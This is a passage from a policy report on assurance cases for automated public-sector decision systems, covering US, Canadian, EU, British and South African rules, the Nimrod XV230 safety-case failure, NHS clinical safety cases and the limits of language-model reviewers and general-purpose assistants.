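| At least one false alarm this year leads to an eviction | Over 99.9% | 5 × 5 = 25 |

The same 15 evictions a year can get either the lowest score possible for an impact that severe or the highest score on the whole scale, depending on how the risk is written. A team using the toolkit should therefore include a time period and a number of people in each risk.

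The toolkit also asks departments to compare the score with their own "risk appetite". That is reasonable for a department's own financial losses, but much less so for hunger, which the claimant bears.

### Federal rules in the United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), binds federal agencies. It replaced a Biden administration memo but kept the idea of minimum safeguards. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

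The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for "decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. The word "actions" matters for systems that only flag people, because stopping a payment is an action even if an official decides the claim later.

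Agencies must test such a system before deployment, complete an impact assessment and monitor the system in use. A summary by the software company FairNow also lists independent review, human oversight, operator training and a way for people to appeal. According to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, agencies had 365 days, or until April 2026, to document these practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must publish the waiver.

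The memo contains the clearest duty to stop using a system. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue a high-impact system that performs badly, and must stop using it if they can't properly mitigate its risks. But the Office of Management and Budget states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue to enforce it. Compliance depends on the agencies and the White House. In the 2025 federal inventory, most of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

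### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to score each system with an assessment questionnaire. The score places the system on one of four levels, which determine its safeguards. Experts must review any system above the lowest level before it goes live, and a person must make the final decision at the top two levels. Departments must also test for bias, monitor results, publish the assessment and tell people how to challenge a decision.

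Officials can lower the score by describing their safeguards. If their answers earn at least 80% of the points for mitigation, the system's risk score falls by 15%. A system with 55% of the possible risk points would be on the third level, which runs from 51% to 75%. The deduction would lower its score to about 47% and move it to the second level, where the directive doesn't require a person to make the final decision. The deduction makes sense if the safeguards work, but the questionnaire records only that they exist.

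### The South African judgment

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults with almost no income. The social security agency checked applicants automatically against government databases and their bank accounts. Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules and won in January 2025.

The High Court of South Africa's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes how the checks failed. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them after their circumstances had changed. The bank check treated every deposit as income. If a woman's brother sent her R700 to buy shoes for his children, she would exceed the monthly limit of R624 and lose the grant. The agency's own reports had called this check a "blunt instrument".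 Rejected applicants could appeal, but the rules barred them from submitting new evidence, so she could not have explained the R700.

The judge accepted that a scheme of this size needs protection against fraud, but held that the automated bank check was unfair, unreasonable and contrary to the constitutional rights to equality and social security. No one had to show how often the checks went wrong. The evidence included sworn statements from individual applicants, which the government did not contradict.

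The judge also inferred that the government kept using the checks to save money. Take-up figures are limited evidence for this because they don't isolate the effect of automation. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new rules took effect in April 2022. Wits University attributes the fall to the digital process, but the same rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350.

Another part of the judgment comes closer to requiring an assurance case. The High Court of South Africa relied on an earlier ruling that a government must explain why its policy is reasonable when it is challenged over social rights. The government has to disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. An agency with an assurance case would already have much of this material when someone sued, instead of having to reconstruct its reasons afterwards.

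The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people receive the SRD grant, and the government says it cannot finalise the policy meant to replace it until the court rules. The court also admitted the Global Center on AI Governance as a "friend of the court", an outside party that offers legal argument. The centre argues that automating grants without safeguards can be harmful and discriminatory, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*.

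### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Hazard analysis | Explicit argument | Independent review | Monitoring | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Not for most stand-alone systems | Yes | Yes, if the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk |
| British equality duty | For equality only | Reasons, if someone sues | Optional | Yes, the duty continues | No, but a court can rule the use unlawful |
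| British transparency standard | A list of main risks | No | No | No | No |
| British risk toolkit | Recommended | No | No | Recommended | No |
| US federal memo | Yes, in the impact assessment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian directive | By questionnaire | No | Yes, above the lowest level | Yes | No explicit duty |
| South African judgment (under appeal) | No set method | Reasons, if someone sues | By the courts | The state must keep its policy under review | A court can strike down the rules |

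Most of the legal instruments call for some kind of hazard analysis, and most call for monitoring. An explicit argument is the element most often missing, and courts demand one only after a claimant has found a lawyer and brought a case.

### What an assurance case would add to a questionnaire

A completed questionnaire and an assurance case both describe the system, its purpose, the people it affects, the harms they could suffer and the oversight arrangements. An agency should write these down once. Its answers under Article 27 can provide the context for the top claim and a first list of losses, and the provider's test results can serve as evidence about the model. The AI Act already allows some reuse of this kind. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* shows that the rights assessment complements an existing data protection assessment where the two cover the same ground.

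The assurance case adds a link between an answer and its evidence. If the invented agency is asked what it will do when a hold leaves someone without money, it could write that claimants can request an emergency payment and receive it within 48 hours. That answer is complete and accurate, so a regulator would have no reason to query it. In the assurance case, the same answer has to support the claim that nobody is left without a remedy, so someone has to consider the claimants who are too frightened to ask.

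An assurance case also connects the answers to one another. Without it, an agency can enter the weekly number of holds in one box and the review time in another without anyone checking whether reviewers can keep up. A monitoring plan can list what the agency will measure without stating which result would prove the agency wrong.

Officials may object that they already have too many forms, and most systems, such as a tool that sorts change-of-address requests, do not need an assurance case. Agencies could use Canada's levels to decide, and require a full case only for systems on the top two. The skills shortage that FRA found is a more serious objection, since people who struggle with a questionnaire will probably write a poor argument, and a poor argument can look more convincing than a poor form. An agency without the skills could start with the forms it already has to complete, and add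 to each important answer what evidence shows that it is true and what finding would make the agency suspend the system.

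## Whether assurance cases make systems safer

There is little evidence that assurance cases prevent harm, though such evidence would be the obvious reason for an agency to write one. The best-known investigation of a safety case concerns one that failed.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 refuelled in flight and turned towards its mission area in Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. Fire broke through the hull within a minute. The crew headed for Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before it could land, killing all 14 people on board.

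Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage. It most likely overflowed during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in through joints. The danger came from design decisions dating back to the 1960s. Officials had a chance to notice it when they commissioned a safety case. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* says that BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

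The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists what the writers of the case got wrong:

- They cited a system for detecting and suppressing fires in the compartment. It had neither.
- They wrote that the pipe was in use only while the engines were starting. In fact, crews used it throughout the flight.
- They relied on the pipe's insulation, which had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
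- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988. If the estimate covered all the couplings on an aircraft, it would take more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night to produce that many.

People who flew or repaired the aircraft could probably have corrected all four mistakes. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official inquiry, explained in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of the staff at the aircraft's base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint session while about 40% of the risks were still unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

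In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that an aircraft which had flown for 30 years must be safe. Budget cuts and reorganisations had also distracted the people responsible for safety. He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the armed forces write them in-house with a major role for frontline staff. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records the government's plan for a military aviation authority, which began work in April 2010.

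Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This can't be proved, but it is plausible because anyone who looked inside the compartment would have seen that it had no fire suppression. The bad case may also have increased the danger, since readers who believed there was fire suppression had less reason to worry about the fuel. A benefits agency would create the same false reassurance if its case cited a weekend payment desk that had since closed.

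After the reforms, the Military Aviation Authority acknowledged that safety cases were still too often just collections of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to a claim.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, has criticised safety cases in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her objections. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and ignore the rest, a tendency called confirmation bias. They often start after the design is complete, when problems are expensive to fix, and they may treat the document as the goal. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate safety arguments but do little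 to make the system safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

Hawkins accepts the criticisms but blames how people write cases, not the idea of a case. In his method, engineers build one level of the argument, then look for challenges to it before building the next. In his example, engineers propose that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, and split this into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. They might then ask whether the list of hazards is complete. Hawkins also keeps the argument about hazards separate from arguments about how far to trust the evidence, because readers lose track of the danger when the two are mixed. The pump example illustrates the method but doesn't show that teams who use it find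 more hazards.

Writing defeaters early helps only if somebody wants to find them. An agency could appoint an opponent to try to defeat the case, but the Nimrod case failed even though it had an independent adviser. The agency should therefore judge the opponent by results. If six months of criticism have changed nothing, either the case was unusually good or the opponent has not tried hard to find its flaws.

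A regulator could also challenge the case. A contributor to the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* (2014) discussion described Leveson's worry that a regulator who reads the developer's argument will adopt the developer's way of thinking. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked in reply why confirmation bias doesn't plague civil aviation's designated engineering representatives, who approve designs on behalf of the American regulator, often while working for the manufacturer. His point is fair in that other ways of certifying products are open to the same bias. But the Boeing 737 crashes a few years later weaken it, since the approval process had approved a design that depended on a single sensor.

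Inspectors can at least learn what a bad safety case looks like. The guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has one appendix on common problems with safety cases and another on the Nimrod findings.

Leveson promotes a rival method and Hawkins works at York, where researchers developed GSN, so neither is neutral. Leveson's objection seems right about cases written late by people who need them approved. It applies equally to an impact assessment that an agency writes about its own model, so it is a reason to have opponents challenge such documents rather than to prefer questionnaires.

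### What researchers have measured

*Safety Cases*, a review of research on the method, identifies three questions that still require work: what needs safety cases could meet, how they would meet them, and whether they do so efficiently. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found that little was known even about what safety experts considered the method's benefits and challenges.

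Counting accidents is unlikely to settle whether assurance cases work. Suppose one government system in 50 causes a serious incident each year, and assurance cases would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year, researchers would need about 2,300 systems with assurance cases and 2,300 without. British departments have published records of only 125 systems. Comparing industries doesn't help much either, because those that require safety cases also tend to have strict inspectors and well-trained staff.

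A smaller experiment could test part of the claim. Researchers could give several teams the same description of a benefits system with 20 hidden hazards, ask half the teams to write an assurance case and half to fill in a questionnaire, and count the hazards each team finds. This would be more informative than another worked example, although it would not show whether managers would act on the hazards their teams found.

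Proponents of methods that calculate confidence in an argument also usually support them with worked examples. The NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually presented one example in which the answer looked plausible, and seldom ran controlled experiments or checked their methods against past projects. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods can also give implausible answers.

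Two simple formulas, cruder than the published methods, show how this can happen. Suppose the invented agency is 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims in its case.

| What changes | Multiply the confidences | Average them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 95% |
| Confidence in one sub-claim falls to 20% | 17% | 76% |
| An official splits one sub-claim into ten, each at 95% | 51% | 95% |

Averaging the confidence scores of sub-claims hides any that is probably false. Multiplying the scores gives a lower result when the agency describes the same system in more detail, and assumes that the sub-claims are independent. Neither formula can account for a hazard that no sub-claim mentions, so an agency would do better to list its unresolved doubts than to publish a percentage.

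### Clinical safety cases in England

The closest large public-sector use of the method is in England's National Health Service (NHS), where the law requires two safety cases for digital health technology. Under the DCB0129 standard, the manufacturer shows how it has dealt with the risks of its product. Under DCB0160, each organisation that uses the product assesses the risks of using it in its own setting. Clinical staff trained in digital safety must carry out the assessments. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains that the argument in such a case is usually about how people have dealt with each risk, so meeting a list of technical standards isn't enough.

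Because nobody monitors compliance centrally, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) drew on freedom of information requests sent to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Replies came from 204 organisations, and 178 gave usable figures. These covered 14,747 deployments, with a product counted once for each organisation that used it. Where organisations supplied data on safety cases, 17.3% of deployments had both safety cases, 13.3% had one, and about 70% had neither. In the median organisation, about a quarter of deployments had both. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, and 16 had no safety case for anything they used.

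Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 deployments lack documented assurance. They appear to have applied the 70% to all 14,747, although their compliance rates for organisations cover only 9,292. The true total could be higher or lower, depending on the organisations that couldn't or wouldn't say. Some may not know what they use. One organisation reported 1,115 technologies, while three NHS trusts reported only three each, which is hard to believe of a modern health service. An agency needs a reliable list of its systems before it can decide which need an assurance case.

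The study counted documents, so it doesn't show how good the safety cases are or whether they protect patients. A hospital may use a product carefully without any paperwork, or have complete paperwork as poor as the Nimrod's. Researchers could compare incidents involving products with and without safety cases, but the results would be hard to interpret because well-run hospitals may write more safety cases, prevent more incidents and report more of those that occur. The study does show that a legal duty to write safety cases achieves little if nobody checks whether they exist.

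### What a small agency could afford

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Large cases can take months to write. A case for a benefits model takes far less work, but an organisation with many systems would still need a lot of staff time. The median NHS trust that gave figures used 49 technologies. If each local safety case took five working days, the trust would need 245 days, more than one person's working year. The organisation with 1,115 technologies would need about 25 people for a year.

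Agencies may also lack the money for an assurance case. One that cost as much as Nimrod's would use up at least 8% of what DWP's advances model directly saved in three years. A small agency whose model saves much less should ask whether it can afford to use the model safely.

Agencies could divide the work as the NHS does. Twenty councils that buy the same fraud model could share one case about the model, and each could write a short case about its own letters, reviewers and emergency payments. Councils will be tempted to skip the local case, but that is where they could catch a fault like the Dutch "1x1" mark, which debt collectors misread.

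A small agency would do better to have its own staff write the claims in the local case in plain sentences, and to spend its consultancy budget on somebody who will challenge them. Councils might be tempted to have consultants write the case instead. Haddon-Cave describes consultants who produced large amounts of paperwork about aircraft they may never have visited.

### Language models as reviewers

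Software might reduce the work of reviewing assurance cases. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, then used prompts containing those rules to have four language models review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They judged how coherent, useful and informative each review was. Most of the models did fairly well, with DeepSeek-R1 performing best, GPT-4.1 second, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind. The models sometimes invented details, and some of their comments were too general to help the people who had written the cases. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

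Developers have since released much more capable models, so these results probably understate what a model can do now. Access to the facts will remain a problem. A model that read only the Nimrod safety case could have flagged that many hazards were still open, but it couldn't have detected that the compartment had no fire suppression.

An agency could reasonably use a model to look for flaws in a draft assurance case before paying a person to challenge it, so that the person could concentrate on the facts. It shouldn't treat the model's review as independent if the same model helped write the draft, because the model may miss the same problems both times.

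### General-purpose assistants

An assurance case concerns a stated use of a particular system. Officials now also use general-purpose assistants built on large language models, and these will attempt almost any task a user can describe. Using policing as their main example, Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that such tools undermine the usual ways of assuring AI.

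To build a model for one task, developers have to define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure errors. A department that adopts an assistant can skip these steps and just write an instruction. There may be no agreed standard for a good summary of a witness statement, and a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Bias is also harder to measure when it lies in the wording, for instance if an assistant describes the same behaviour as "aggressive" in one ethnic group and "distressed" in another.

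Relins and Birks also doubt that human review solves the problem. An official who receives a risk score can add facts that the model lacked, but finding what a polished summary omits requires reading the original documents, which takes the time that the assistant was meant to save. The official may also trust the summary too readily. Relins and Birks cite an experiment with nearly 77,000 people in which changes that made language models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

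An agency that cites a high benchmark score in its assurance case still has to show that the test resembles its own work. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 1,304 papers about benchmarks for AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with little supervision. They looked for realistic public-sector tasks that form part of a whole process, and for measures of cost and fairness as well as success. No benchmark met all their criteria.

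Relins and Birks recommend a purpose-built tool wherever one is feasible. They want police to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers can show how the models behave in specific police tasks, and they want an independent body with the power to end the pause or suspend a system. The case for a pause is strongest where a mistake could wrongly deprive someone of their liberty or leave a child in danger. Its practical weakness is that individual staff initiate much of the use, and some may continue without telling anyone.

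Their argument is less convincing for narrow tasks with checkable answers. Suppose reviewers at the invented agency use an assistant to summarise claimants' letters. The agency can test whether the summaries leave out urgent needs, even though nobody can assure the broader claim that "the assistant is safe". Staff could compare 500 past letters in which claimants say they have run out of food or medicine with the assistant's summaries. If no summary leaves out the need, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the omission rate is below about 0.6%. If the agency receives 3,000 such letters a year, up to about 18 people's needs could still go unnoticed.

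The result applies only to the version tested, and Relins and Birks point out that approval of one version gives no assurance about the next. But the agency can keep the 500 letters and repeat the test before it accepts an update, if its contract lets it refuse one. The records also need to identify the version they apply to. The criteria in *Defeater Cards*, by Gohar and colleagues, include linking each doubt to the version in which someone found it.

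The agency can also make claims about its own procedures that don't depend on the version. For example, it could claim that no official rules against a claimant without reading the claimant's letter. Reading all 20,000 letters at five minutes each would take about 1,670 hours a year, but reading only those in the 5,000 claims where reviewers find errors would take about 420. Computer logs can show that an official opened a letter but not that they read it, so an auditor should also ask a sample of officials what the letters said.

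That rule protects people only from adverse decisions. A claimant whose review ends well may still have waited without food because a summary left out a sentence, so the agency also needs a quick way to find urgent letters. A model built only to flag these letters would be easier to assure than the assistant, because staff could label past letters and count the urgent ones it missed.
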